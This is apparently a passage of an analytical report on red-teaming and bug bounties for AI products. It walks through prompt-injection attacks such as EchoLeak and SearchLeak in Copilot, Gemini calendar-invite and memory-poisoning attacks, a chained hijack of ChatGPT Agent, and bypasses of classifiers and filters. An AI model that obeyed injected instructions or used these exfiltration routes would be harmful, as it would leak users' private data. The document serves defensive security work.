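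A source told the Financial Times, in *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, that McKinsey stored the files separately. CodeWall told the newspaper that it had obtained a list of file names, which is compatible with separate storage. Such a list can still be damaging if it shows who the clients are.

*CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), an independent critique, distinguishes between data an attacker could reach, data the attacker opened and data the attacker took. CodeWall mostly describes data that could be reached, while McKinsey says it has no evidence that client data was opened. Both could be right, because an agent can count the rows in a database without reading them. CodeWall published no screenshots or samples that would settle the matter. The critique also questions the claim of full access within two hours, because this kind of injection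 usually extracts data slowly.

CodeWall writes that its agent combined the injection with an IDOR to read individual employees' search histories, which showed what they were working on. This is harder to reconcile with McKinsey's account, because a consultant's searches could easily name a client. Perhaps the agent opened only a few harmless entries, or perhaps McKinsey defines client information narrowly. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended CodeWall's post before it appeared. If so, the figures are less likely to be wildly wrong, but only Price has said this, and McKinsey could have corrected the post without endorsing it. Wharton's overview, *Developments in Accountable AI*, nonetheless repeats the number of messages as fact.

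Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, so the most serious possibility was that an attacker with write access could change how it answered every consultant. They could have removed its safety instructions, for example, or made it slip confidential information into documents meant for clients. CodeWall doesn't claim to have changed anything, but it says such a change would leave no log trail. The critique reasonably calls this too absolute, since it depends on how McKinsey records changes to its database. Even if a red team had spent weeks testing Lilli's answers, its results would have stopped applying as soon as somebody rewrote the prompts.

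Price also told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration tests had missed the flaw for more than two years. McKinsey has not confirmed this publicly. CodeWall published no evidence of when the flaw first appeared, so a recent update could have introduced it.

CodeWall's permission to test is also in doubt. Price argues that McKinsey's public disclosure policy amounted to explicit authorisation. According to the critique, nobody has confirmed whether the policy covered Lilli, and no disclosure policy gives blanket permission to go through a live database. McKinsey appears to have cooperated, but researchers shouldn't have to rely on a company's cooperation.

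### Scope beyond the chat window

None of the three companies has published enough about its internal testing to show whether a red team examined these products, or what the team was told to try. Still, the cases show fairly clearly what a test limited to the chat window would miss. The scope statement for the imaginary email assistant was broader, but a test that followed it would still have missed McHire's staff login, because the attacker it described could only send things to the user or publish web pages.

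That scope should also include attempts to get in through every login page, including those for staff, suppliers and support. The company should give testers a list of its accounts and ask them to look for others, since forgotten accounts won't be on the list. Testers also need a working account at each level of access. Carroll and Curry found nothing useful as applicants and saw the record lookup only after logging in as a restaurant.

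The test should cover every endpoint, including those the chat page doesn't use. A tester with two accounts can try each request from one account on records that belong to the other. This work is dull but takes little effort, and unlike testing for prompt injection, it doesn't require repeated trials, even to check a fix.

The scope should list stored conversations separately. Testers should find out where the product keeps prompts, uploaded files and answers, for how long, and who can read them. Wharton's overview describes another leak as a familiar misconfiguration that became worse because the company logged every interaction. Deleting old conversations limits what the next flaw can expose, though a company may want to keep them for training or quality checks. The system prompts need protection against editing as well as reading, so the product should fail the test if anyone without the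 right permission can edit them.

Suppliers are the hardest part to include. McDonald's publicly blamed Paradox, which had created the account and run the system. Tony Smales, a technology consultant, told Communications of the ACM that McDonald's should have demanded proof before launch that no default passwords remained. But he blamed Paradox for the immediate failure, because the account was outside McDonald's single sign-on. Adam Pilton of the security firm Heimdal said in the same article that such failures often happen when each side assumes the other will deal with the password.

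One supplier's weakness can also affect many clients. Krebs on Security found that malware had stolen passwords from a Paradox developer in June 2025. It also found that the developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large companies, including Lockheed Martin and Pepsi. Paradox replied that few of the stolen passwords still worked and that it had required single sign-on since 2020. The stolen data included the developer's single sign-on login, though Krebs doesn't report that anyone used it to read applicants' data.

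A client's disclosure policy may offer little help with any of this. BCG, another consultancy, forbids researchers from accessing third parties' systems and withholds its safe harbour from anyone who does. BCG can't give permission on another company's behalf, but an outsider often can't tell where the client's system ends and the supplier's begins. If a ban like BCG's had applied to McHire, it could have excluded the part with the flaws. A client's contract can require the supplier to accept reports and to allow tests of the client's own part of the system. The client should also keep its list of suppliers current, because a change of owner can change who answers a researcher's email. Workday (2025) completed its purchase of Paradox three months after the McHire report.

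Finally, the rules should limit how much real data a tester may open. Two test accounts are often enough to prove a missing ownership check, and a tester who unexpectedly reaches a real person's record can stop there and report it. An automated agent needs that limit in its settings, because it can request thousands of records before anyone notices. CodeWall told the Financial Times that its agent stopped trying to access files once it had found the flaws. Testers should also log every request and give the log to the company so that it can check what they opened.

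## Attacks that chain several faults: Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT Agent

The flaws at McDonald's, Meta and McKinsey exposed data without involving a model. Other conventional flaws look harmless until an attacker combines them with prompt injection, using each step to make the next one possible. A team testing one component may reasonably accept a weakness in it because another component seems to contain the damage. The team responsible for that other component may be assuming the same about the first.

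In 2025, outsiders found two attacks that each chained several faults. Researchers at a security startup, working uninvited, found one in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office software. A US government team, with OpenAI's cooperation, found the other in the company's ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. Comparing the two cases helps show how access affects what testers find.

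### EchoLeak: from an email to a leak

When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot a question, it retrieves related material from their mailbox, files and Teams chats, then passes it to a language model along with the question. Outsiders can't use the assistant, but they can email the employee, and Copilot may retrieve that email alongside confidential documents.

Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that the startup Aim Security spent about three months reverse engineering Microsoft 365 Copilot. Its research group, Aim Labs, reported an attack it named EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Itay Ravia of Aim Labs published the details that June in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), which explains that the attacker first sends an employee an email containing instructions. When the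 employee later asks Copilot a question, it retrieves the email together with internal material. The model follows the instructions and writes the most sensitive information it can find into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, which sends the information to the attacker's server.

"Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. But they do have to ask Copilot a question that causes it to retrieve the attacker's email. The researchers made this more likely by writing a long email that covered many workplace topics.

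Four defences failed along the way.

| Defence | Purpose | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection classifier | Keep malicious emails away from the model | The email read like instructions to its human recipient |
| Filter on links and images | Remove outside addresses from answers | It recognised the usual notation for an address but missed an alternative one |
| List of allowed image sources | Stop the browser from contacting unknown sites | A Microsoft service on the list would contact outside addresses itself |
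| References under the answer | Show the employee which material Copilot used | The email told its "recipient" never to mention it |

Aim's researchers developed the attack in stages. The first chain required the employee to click a link in Copilot's answer. The second replaced the link with an image but required the employee to accept an invitation to a SharePoint site. The last used a Microsoft Teams service and required no action from the employee. If the researchers had stopped at the first chain, they would have reported a less serious flaw.

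### Severity, repair and evidence of exploitation

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 7.5 (high). GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the flaw, shows that Microsoft judged that the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data, while NVD judged neither to be true. The first judgement is hard to make for a chained attack because it depends on what counts as the vulnerable component. The mailbox lies outside the model but arguably inside Copilot as a whole.

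Microsoft attempted a fix in April and then found further security problems around the flaw in May, according to Goldman. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, dates the complete fix to May, about four months after the report. Goldman's figure of five months roughly matches the time from the report to the public announcement on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told her that five months was on the "(very) high side" for such a flaw, partly because Microsoft needed time to involve the right teams and explain the problem to them. A chain makes such delays more likely, since people who don't normally work together may be responsible for different steps. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

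There is no public evidence that anyone used EchoLeak against a customer. Microsoft told Fortune that its customers were unaffected, Aim knew of no victims, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none". Microsoft didn't say in its statement how it had checked. The check matters because victims probably wouldn't have noticed the attack, since Copilot left the malicious email out of its references.

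Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click attack on a major AI application to cause concrete security damage. Willison (2025), commenting on Ravia's post, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The two descriptions are compatible because, by Ravia's account, earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at malicious content or could take only very limited data.

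Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that can read private data, receives text from attackers and can send data out. Trail of Bits had mapped the same combination in the Comet audit. Removing any one of the three breaks the chain but usually removes something useful too. An assistant that ignores outside email, for example, is safer but can no longer summarise a customer's complaint. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly included options to keep outside communications away from Copilot in some contexts.

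### SearchLeak: another chain in the same product

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another chain in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The security company published it in June, after Microsoft had patched theflaws. This time the victim had to click a link, but it led to a genuine Microsoft site. The link contained text that Copilot's search feature treated as instructions, so Copilot searched the victim's mail and put what it found into an image address.

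Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such content into harmless plain text, but it acted only after Copilot had finished writing. By then the browser had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, which was on the list of allowed image sources and would fetch the attacker's address to analyse the picture.

A tester who examined only finished answers would have seen this safeguard working. Someone reviewing only Bing might also have found nothing alarming, since searching by image requires fetching images. Varonis writes that each of the three weaknesses might seem manageable on its own, but that the attack needed all three.

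The last step closely resembles EchoLeak. Aim had found services in SharePoint and Teams that would contact an outside address on the browser's behalf, and Varonis found one in Bing more than a year after Aim's report. In between, Microsoft (2025) published *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, which lists "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods" among the company's defences. "Deterministic" here means that ordinary code applies the block, as in Perplexity's fix for the calendar flaw. Evidently Microsoft's block did not cover this use of Bing. Varonis recommends checking every allowed site for services that fetch addresses supplied by users, which would deal with the whole class of flaw. Microsoft similarly advises developers to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it.

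The severity ratings for SearchLeak were even less consistent than those for EchoLeak. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft marked SearchLeak critical but scored it only 6.5, while NVD scored it 7.5. For EchoLeak, Microsoft's score was the higher of the two. A company that fixes flaws strictly in order of their scores could easily give a chain the wrong priority.

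### What Microsoft's Copilot bounty pays for

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, pays between $250 and $30,000 for flaws in the consumer version of Copilot. It covers the website, the mobile apps, the versions in Windows and the Edge browser, and Copilot on WhatsApp and Telegram. Researchers must test with personal accounts. The award depends on the type of flaw, its severity and the quality of the report.

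On Microsoft's severity scale for AI flaws, the rating depends mostly on what an attacker gains and whether the victim has to do anything.

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Critical | Stealing another user's data, or taking privileged actions on their behalf, without any interaction from them; copying a confidential model |
| Important | The same theft or actions when the victim has to click; extracting another user's confidential prompts; reconstructing confidential training data |
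| Moderate | Working out whether a confidential record was in the training data |
| Not a vulnerability | Extracting the system prompt |

On this scale, the final version of EchoLeak is Critical, and the first version, which needed a click, is Important. Microsoft called SearchLeak critical even though it also needed a click. This might be because the classes are guidelines and triagers may consider how easy an attack is.

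The bounty normally excludes prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone except the attacker. It also excludes complaints about harmful content. Microsoft decides whether such complaints are in scope for investigation but does not rate their severity.

The exclusion works less well for parts of a chain. Suppose a researcher discovers only that Copilot's filter misses one notation for links. This harms nobody in the researcher's own chat, so the report probably earns nothing. The researcher then has a reason to keep quiet until they find the remaining steps, and Microsoft loses the chance to fix the filter early. Website redirects also usually earn nothing alone, but Microsoft pays if the researcher combines one with another vulnerability to produce something more severe. That rewards people who complete a chain but gives them no reason to report the first step by itself.

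Even a complete chain earns only the single highest award it qualifies for, so the way its faults are classified can greatly affect the payment. Prompt injection falls under "inference manipulation", which has a maximum award of $8,000. Server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a company's server contact an address the attacker chooses, can earn $20,000. Reddy and Gujral classify the last step of EchoLeak as server-side request forgery. A researcher who found a similar chain in consumer Copilot would therefore have good reason to document the web flaw as carefully as the prompt injection.

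The relative price of AI flaws has fallen. In late 2024 Microsoft offered up to $30,000 for inference manipulation. eWeek reported in February 2025 that the company had since begun to pay up to $5,000 for moderate flaws as well. The limit for moderate inference manipulation, however, is $1,000. The lower prices may mean that such reports have become common, or that Microsoft would rather pay for flaws it can fully repair. Its rules also let it refuse to pay for whole categories of vulnerability while it investigates broad mitigations, which could exclude further examples of prompt injection just when outsiders are finding them most easily.

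EchoLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which the standing Copilot bounty doesn't cover. Microsoft ran a separate programme for it from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to participants in its Zero Day Quest hacking event. Anyone else can report a flaw and may be paid under the company's Standard Award Policy. Broad policies like this suit chained attacks, which often cross product boundaries. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reports that, after Microsoft expanded its bounties, it received over 300 additional reports and paid more than $800,000 for flaws that would not have qualified before. The figures cover the whole company, so they don't show how many of the flaws involved AI.

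### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI systems under voluntary agreements with their developers. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its team understand the system's architecture. The team later attacked the released product.

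CAISI found two conventional software flaws and at first thought an attacker couldn't use them because of OpenAI's other security measures. It then combined them with agent hijacking, NIST's term for indirect prompt injection that makes an AI agent take harmful actions. The combination bypassed OpenAI's protections, including several that relied on AI. An attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on other websites the user had logged in to.

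The complete chain worked about half the time. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of runs or the conditions. If attempts were independent, an attacker with three tries would have about an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

A triager could easily have made the same first judgement as CAISI and closed the report. A conventional penetration tester might have recorded two minor flaws, while a specialist in prompt injection might have hijacked the agent and found that the surrounding system limited the damage. CAISI's team included experts in both fields, and it also used ChatGPT Agent to help search for vulnerabilities.

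NIST published a short notice confirming that CAISI had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to identify security issues, and referred readers to the companies' posts for specific improvements. NIST evidently had no objection to sending them to OpenAI's account, but the success rate and repair time still come from OpenAI, whose product failed the test.

### The UK institute's tests

From May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It looked for universal jailbreaks, the kind of flaw for which Anthropic has offered a bounty.

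OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and internal guidance on what counted as misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning OpenAI's monitoring models produced when examining an exchange. During the tests, OpenAI switched off certain defences and its system for banning accounts. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack again.

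This testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI doesn't say how many concerned ChatGPT Agent. It responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or by training its classifiers further. Some flaws in the product's configuration let harmful content enter or leave without triggering moderation. OpenAI credits tests of the entire product with finding these flaws. Testing the moderation classifier alone would have missed them, because the content never reached the classifier.

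OpenAI also reports UK AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing.

### How access affects what testers find

| | Aim Labs | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The product as customers used it | Early access, then the released product | Prototypes, monitors' reasoning, altered models, no account bans |
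| Goal | Steal private data | Find security flaws in an agent | Defeat safeguards against biological misuse |
| Result | A zero-click chain and several variants | Two flaws and a chain with about 50% success | More than a dozen reports |
| Repair | About four months | One business day | Repeated changes during testing |

Testers save time when they have access to information about how a system works. Aim didn't know how Copilot searched a mailbox, so it wrote an email that covered many topics instead of one tailored to the retrieval system. UK AISI could read a monitor's reasoning and see why an attack had succeeded or failed. This information also helps engineers, who can fix a problem more easily when they know its cause.

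Findings from an uninvited researcher are harder to dismiss as a product of laboratory conditions. Aim found EchoLeak with no more access than an attacker could have obtained. OpenAI says that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for malicious users to reach. That is a fair qualification, and companies should be able to support it with evidence. Testers who find an attack with account bans switched off can run it again with bans on and report both results.

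The repair times in the table don't reliably show the value of access, because the flaws and the companies differed. Uninvited researchers sometimes get quick repairs too. SecurityWeek reports that Zenity, the firm that found Comet's calendar flaw, told OpenAI on 4 June 2026 about a vulnerability that let an attacker run a hidden agent with access to a user's connected accounts. OpenAI accepted the report within a day and had fixed the flaw by 8 June. Still, regular meetings remove one cause of delay at Microsoft, which first had to find the right teams and explain the flaw to them.

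The groups also have different interests. Aim sold protection against the kind of attack it publicised, whereas UK AISI says it aims to inform governments about AI risks and help developers improve their security. But a government team that depends on voluntary access needs the developer to keep granting it. Aim could publish a full account once Microsoft had fixed the flaw, while the public knows about the government teams' results mainly through OpenAI.

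### Three defences with a shared weakness

Invented numbers can show why a company should test its defences together. Suppose that the imaginary email assistant has three defences against the theft of private mail. A classifier misses 10% of malicious emails, a filter on the assistant's answers misses 20%, and a block on outgoing requests misses 5%. The attack succeeds only if all three miss it. If they fail independently, the chance is

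0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001,

or one in a thousand. An attacker who sends 100 different emails has about a 10% chance of at least one success.

Now suppose that all three defences use the same piece of code to recognise web addresses, and that 4% of malicious emails use a notation this code can't read. All three defences miss those emails. To keep their individual failure rates the same, let the classifier miss another 6 emails in every hundred, the filter another 16 and the block another 1. If these remaining failures are independent among the other 96 emails, the chance of a successful attack is

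0.04 + 0.96 × (6/96) × (16/96) × (1/96) ≈ 0.0401.

That is about 40 times the earlier figure. With 100 different emails, the attacker now succeeds at least once about 98% of the time.

If three teams each tested one defence, they would report failure rates of 10%, 20% and 5% in both cases. Multiplying those rates gives the correct overall failure rate only in the first case. Testing the whole system with 100 varied emails would probably reveal the problem in the second, because about four would get through. To find out why, the testers need to see how each defence handles every attack. Otherwise, when the classifier blocks an email, they don't learn whether the filter would have missed it. OpenAI removed this difficulty by agreeing to switch off individual defences for UK AISI.

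Even the 4% figure understates the risk if the attacker can learn. An attacker who discovers the unreadable notation will use it in every email, and in this example all of them will succeed.

Real products have weaknesses of this sort. In EchoLeak, the same gap in the filter let through both links and images. The research group FAR.AI found only three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours of testing ChatGPT Agent, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan*. But it warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and use of tools, which could become a single point of failure. In the invented example, a fourth defence that used the same code would also miss the 4% of emails that the code can't read. Cutting off the assistant's access to outside addresses would stop them, because this doesn't depend on recognising an address.

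## Google's bounty: paying for harm to users, not for bad output

Microsoft limits its awards by type of flaw, so the payment for a chained attack can depend on how triagers classify it. Google sets its rewards for AI flaws mainly by the harm to the victim. It can pay $20,000 or more for a prompt injection that unlocks a stranger's front door, but it pays nothing for a jailbreak that produces offensive text for the person who typed it.

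### The rules of 2023

Google has run a bug bounty since 2010 and extended it to generative AI on 26 October 2023, three months after it and other AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. In *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*, Richardson and Hansen (2023) wrote that generative AI raised new concerns, such as unfair bias, model manipulation and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The rules that Google (2023) published the same day were narrower, excluding hallucinations and not mentioning bias.

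Most qualifying attacks had to affect someone other than the attacker. A prompt injection counted if the victim couldn't see it and it changed their account or anything they owned. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, counted only if the model's output then changed a victim's account or data. Model theft was an exception, since the victim is Google. The rules also excluded harm already possible with other tools, such as getting a model to give a dangerous answer that anyone could find online.

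Google handled these reports through its bounty for abuse risks, which are product features that can cause damage when someone uses them in an unexpected way. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* give the example of posting enough fake reviews to change a business's rating on Google Maps. A panel rated each report's impact and probability as high, medium or low. A report rated high on both could earn up to $13,337, and one rated low on both earned only public credit.

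After a year, Google had received over 140 reports about generative AI and paid more than $50,000. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* says that about one report in six led a product team to make a change, about the same rate as in Google's other bounties. But the AI reports were harder to reproduce, even with clear instructions and a video. When an attack failed, staff couldn't tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the attack worked only once in a hundred attempts.

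### The reward table of 2025

*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program on 6 October 2025, which combined the rewards for abuse and security flaws in one table. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, a flaw qualifies only if interaction with a generative model is an integral part of it. A flaw like the one in Meta AI, where the attacker changed a number in an edit request, would presumably go to Google's ordinary bounty.

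In the table below, the two highest rewards come from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, and those for phishing and model theft come from McDade (2025), *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. The amounts in the last three rows are less certain because they come from VPNHub and from *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* on Particle.news, a news aggregator.

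| Category | What the attacker does | Highest base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data, with a clear security impact | $20,000 |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Obtains a victim's private information without their approval | $15,000 |
| Phishing enablement | Plants lasting content on a Google site that could deceive other users | $5,000 |
| Model theft | Copies a confidential model's parameters | $5,000 |
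| Context manipulation | Makes a lasting change to what a victim's assistant remembers or relies on | $5,000 |
| Access-control bypass | Gets past limits on who can reach data | Less than $5,000 |
| Cross-user denial of service | Persistently stops the product from working for someone else | Less than $5,000, and as little as $100 in some products |

An eighth category covers using server features without authorisation.

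Rewards also depend on the product. The flagship tier contains the AI features of Google Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications, such as Gmail and Calendar. The standard tier includes the coding agent Jules, the less central Workspace applications, and AI Studio, where developers try out Google's models. Most of Google's other AI features fall into a third tier. A rogue action earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product and up to $15,000 in a standard one. Data exfiltration earns up to $15,000 in both tiers and up to $10,000 in the third.

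Google then applies multipliers for the quality of the report and the novelty of the flaw. Together they can raise a reward by half, which lifts the maximum from $20,000 to $30,000. A good report of a familiar attack should therefore earn less than an equally good report of a new one.

Google's table sets rewards by consequence, so researchers have less reason to argue over technical labels. An attack that steals mail from Gmail could earn $15,000 whatever technique it uses, while Microsoft pays at most $8,000 for prompt injection. But the first step of an attack chain may earn nothing by itself, as in Microsoft's bounty.

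### What Google has paid

Google said in October 2025 that it had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related flaws. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* later put the total for that year alone at over $890,000, about 5% of all Google's bug bounty payments. Reports differ on how much of this Google paid in the new programme's first three months. heise's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025* gives $390,000, and TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* gives $350,000.

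Much of the money went to researchers whom Google had invited. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an AI hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025 that produced over 70 reports and more than $400,000 in rewards, close to half the year's total for AI. In 2024, according to Google (2025), an event on products built on language models brought 35 reports and over $87,000 in rewards, while the bounty's 150 or so AI reports earned about $55,000. The standing offer therefore accounts for less of the spending than its publicity suggests. This doesn't show that an open bounty is a poor way to find flaws, because invited hackers are unusually skilled and may get more help from Google's staff.

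The $430,000 figure is also hard to reconcile with the others, because the rewards from 2024 and the Tokyo event already total more than $540,000. Google may count event rewards separately, or may have paid some of them later. In October 2025, SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $458,000 at Live Hacking Event* reported the rewards from an event in Mexico, and that total had grown to $566,000 by the annual review.

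In spring 2026 Google overhauled its bounties for Android and Chrome. Paganini (2026), in *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, reports that the top Android reward rose to $1.5 million while Chrome payouts fell. SecurityWeek adds that Google began phasing out some Chrome bonuses after a surge of submissions made with AI. Neither article describes a change to the AI programme's rewards or its exclusion of jailbreaks.

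### A calendar invitation that opens the shutters

In August 2025 the researchers Nassi, Cohen and Yair published 14 attacks on assistants that use Google's Gemini models. In some of them, the attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the victim later asks Gemini about upcoming events, it reads the invitation, treats the title as an instruction and uses one of the tools it can reach. If the victim has connected Gemini to their home, the attacker can open the shutters or switch the lights on and off.

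Tom's Hardware reports that SafeBreach, the security company involved in the research, rated 73% of the threats it analysed as high or critical. SafeBreach has a commercial interest in high ratings, but an attacker who can operate devices in someone's house is clearly a security problem. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* (2025) notes that Google has since introduced mitigations.

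The new programme treats attacks like this as rogue actions. OODAloop reports that Google's examples include a prompt injection that makes Google Home unlock a door. SecurityWeek states that prompt injections are out of scope, but the exclusion applies to direct prompt injection, where users type the manipulative text themselves and affect only their own session. An indirect injection qualifies if it causes one of the harms in the table.

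A user who persuades the same Gemini model to write something offensive receives text they asked for, whereas the person who sent the invitation changed something in another person's home. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes the test for the top category, which requires an attack to "modify the state of the victim's account or data with a clear security impact".

With this test, a triager can check whether a light came on without judging how offensive a piece of writing is. The test also directs money towards attacks that ordinary users can't easily avoid, since the victim here only asked about their schedule.

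### Cases close to the line

Evoke Security (2025) describes a version of the invitation attack that makes Gemini show the victim offensive text. The victim didn't ask for the text, but the attack doesn't change their account or reveal their data, so it doesn't count as a rogue action or exfiltration. Google would probably call it a content issue. Google might classify it differently if the invitation told Gemini to show offensive text in every later conversation, because the attacker would then have made a lasting change to the victim's assistant. That looks like context manipulation, which can earn up to $5,000.

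Under the old rules, it was harder to get paid for attacks that made lasting changes. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes an attack that planted false information in the memory Gemini keeps about a user, where it could influence answers long after the user had forgotten the document or message that planted it. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low, which earned credit but no money on the old grid. The researcher objected that the effect on an individual could be significant. Google has partly accepted that view by creating a category for context manipulation, though its panel could still decide that a particular false memory is too trivial to reward.

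Some attacks fit more than one category. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Miggo used another invitation to make Gemini summarise a user's private meetings and put the summary in a new calendar event. The attack both exposed private information and changed the user's calendar. Google says its panel will pay the highest reward that applies, so the researcher wouldn't lose money by reporting the attack under a lower-paying category.

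### Why jailbreaks earn nothing

Google's one-year review gave several reasons for excluding jailbreaks from the bounty. They usually affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact on users hard to judge. Duplicate reports are also hard to identify. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but if two people get the same forbidden answer by using different stories in their prompts, it's unclear whether they have found one flaw or two. Finally, a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so preventing them all may be impossible.

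Indirect prompt injections, like jailbreaks, may have endless variations, so the number of variations doesn't explain why Google treats the two differently. Google can pay for reports of indirect prompt injection because it can count and limit the consequences. If fifty invitations unlock a door, one confirmation step may stop them all. The consequence of a jailbreak is the forbidden answer itself. A classifier can block some answers, but someone still has to decide which ones are harmful, and a new wording may get past the classifier.

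In 2025 Google also argued that a bounty is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", including alignment issues, where a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intended. Kotsovinos and Flynn direct people to the feedback function inside each product instead. This function records details such as the model version and the user's context, which safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and plan long-term training across the whole model.

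That is a good reason to collect reports through the product, because a researcher often can't see which version of a model answered. It's a weaker reason not to pay for them, since Google could attach the same details to a bounty report. In 2024 it said it would look for ways to do so while protecting privacy. The need for long-term training is a stronger reason not to pay. A bounty normally leads to a specific repair that someone can test, whereas a report of bad output may become one of many examples in a later round of training, and the person who sent it may never learn whether it made a difference.

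### Harm outside the session

The main weakness of Google's rule is that a conversation can harm people who had no part in it. If a jailbreak gives someone usable instructions for a weapon, the potential victims are strangers, who can be harmed even if the user's own account is unchanged. Google also excludes answers that are already available elsewhere, which sensibly rules out much of what jailbreakers produce. That exclusion doesn't apply to an answer that would really help an attacker, but the rule about the user's own session excludes it anyway.

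Google concedes that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects", and researchers have repeatedly asked it to pay for them. In 2024 it said it planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and to develop ways of measuring their impact and recognising duplicates. Grants let Google pay for the work without having to price every successful prompt, but they reach fewer people than an open offer. Another option is to pay only for jailbreaks that work across many dangerous requests, as Anthropic has done.

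The rule also leaves out harm that involves no attacker. Someone who follows false medical advice from a chatbot is a victim in the ordinary sense, but Google's bounty rules class the answer as a content issue. A bounty that paid for every false answer would be hard to run, since anyone could find such answers by asking enough questions. The feedback function can gather these reports in large numbers, and an exception in Google's policy on prohibited uses lets journalists, academics and security researchers report vulnerabilities there too. But it pays no reward, so professional bug hunters have little reason to spend weeks on the outputs that might do the most damage outside the chat.

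## OpenAI's two public bounties: security and safety

OpenAI has separate bounty programmes for security flaws and abuse, whereas Google combined its rewards for the two in AI products. OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023 and its safety bounty in March 2026. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounties for other organisations, hosts both. The safety bounty pays much less, and it accepts reports of a hijacked agent only if the attack works at least half the time.

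### The security bounty

OpenAI launched its security bounty on 11 April 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000 depending on severity. According to Fortune (2023), researchers could also examine the channels OpenAI used to share data with outside providers.

The model's output was out of scope. The South African technology site Hypertext reported that OpenAI would not pay for jailbreaks, or for getting the model to say bad things or explain how to do bad things. The rules also barred researchers from publishing their findings. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* adds that people could report safety problems with the model through a separate form.

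OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) raised the maximum bounty to $100,000 for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings" and introduced temporary bonuses for selected types of flaw. The same post announced that the security firm SpecterOps would continuously run simulated attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems, which is closer to an open-ended penetration test than to a bounty.

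### What the safety bounty accepts

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a bounty for problems that pose "meaningful abuse and safety risks" without necessarily being security vulnerabilities.

| Accepted | What a report might show |
|---|---|
| Hijacked agents | An attacker's text makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information, at least 50% of the time |
| Other harmful actions by agents | An OpenAI agent performs a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale, or does something else that could plausibly cause material harm |
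| Leaks of proprietary information | A model's output reveals confidential information about its reasoning, or another flaw exposes company secrets |
| Evasion of account controls | A user gets past limits on automation, makes an account look more trustworthy than it is, or evades a ban |

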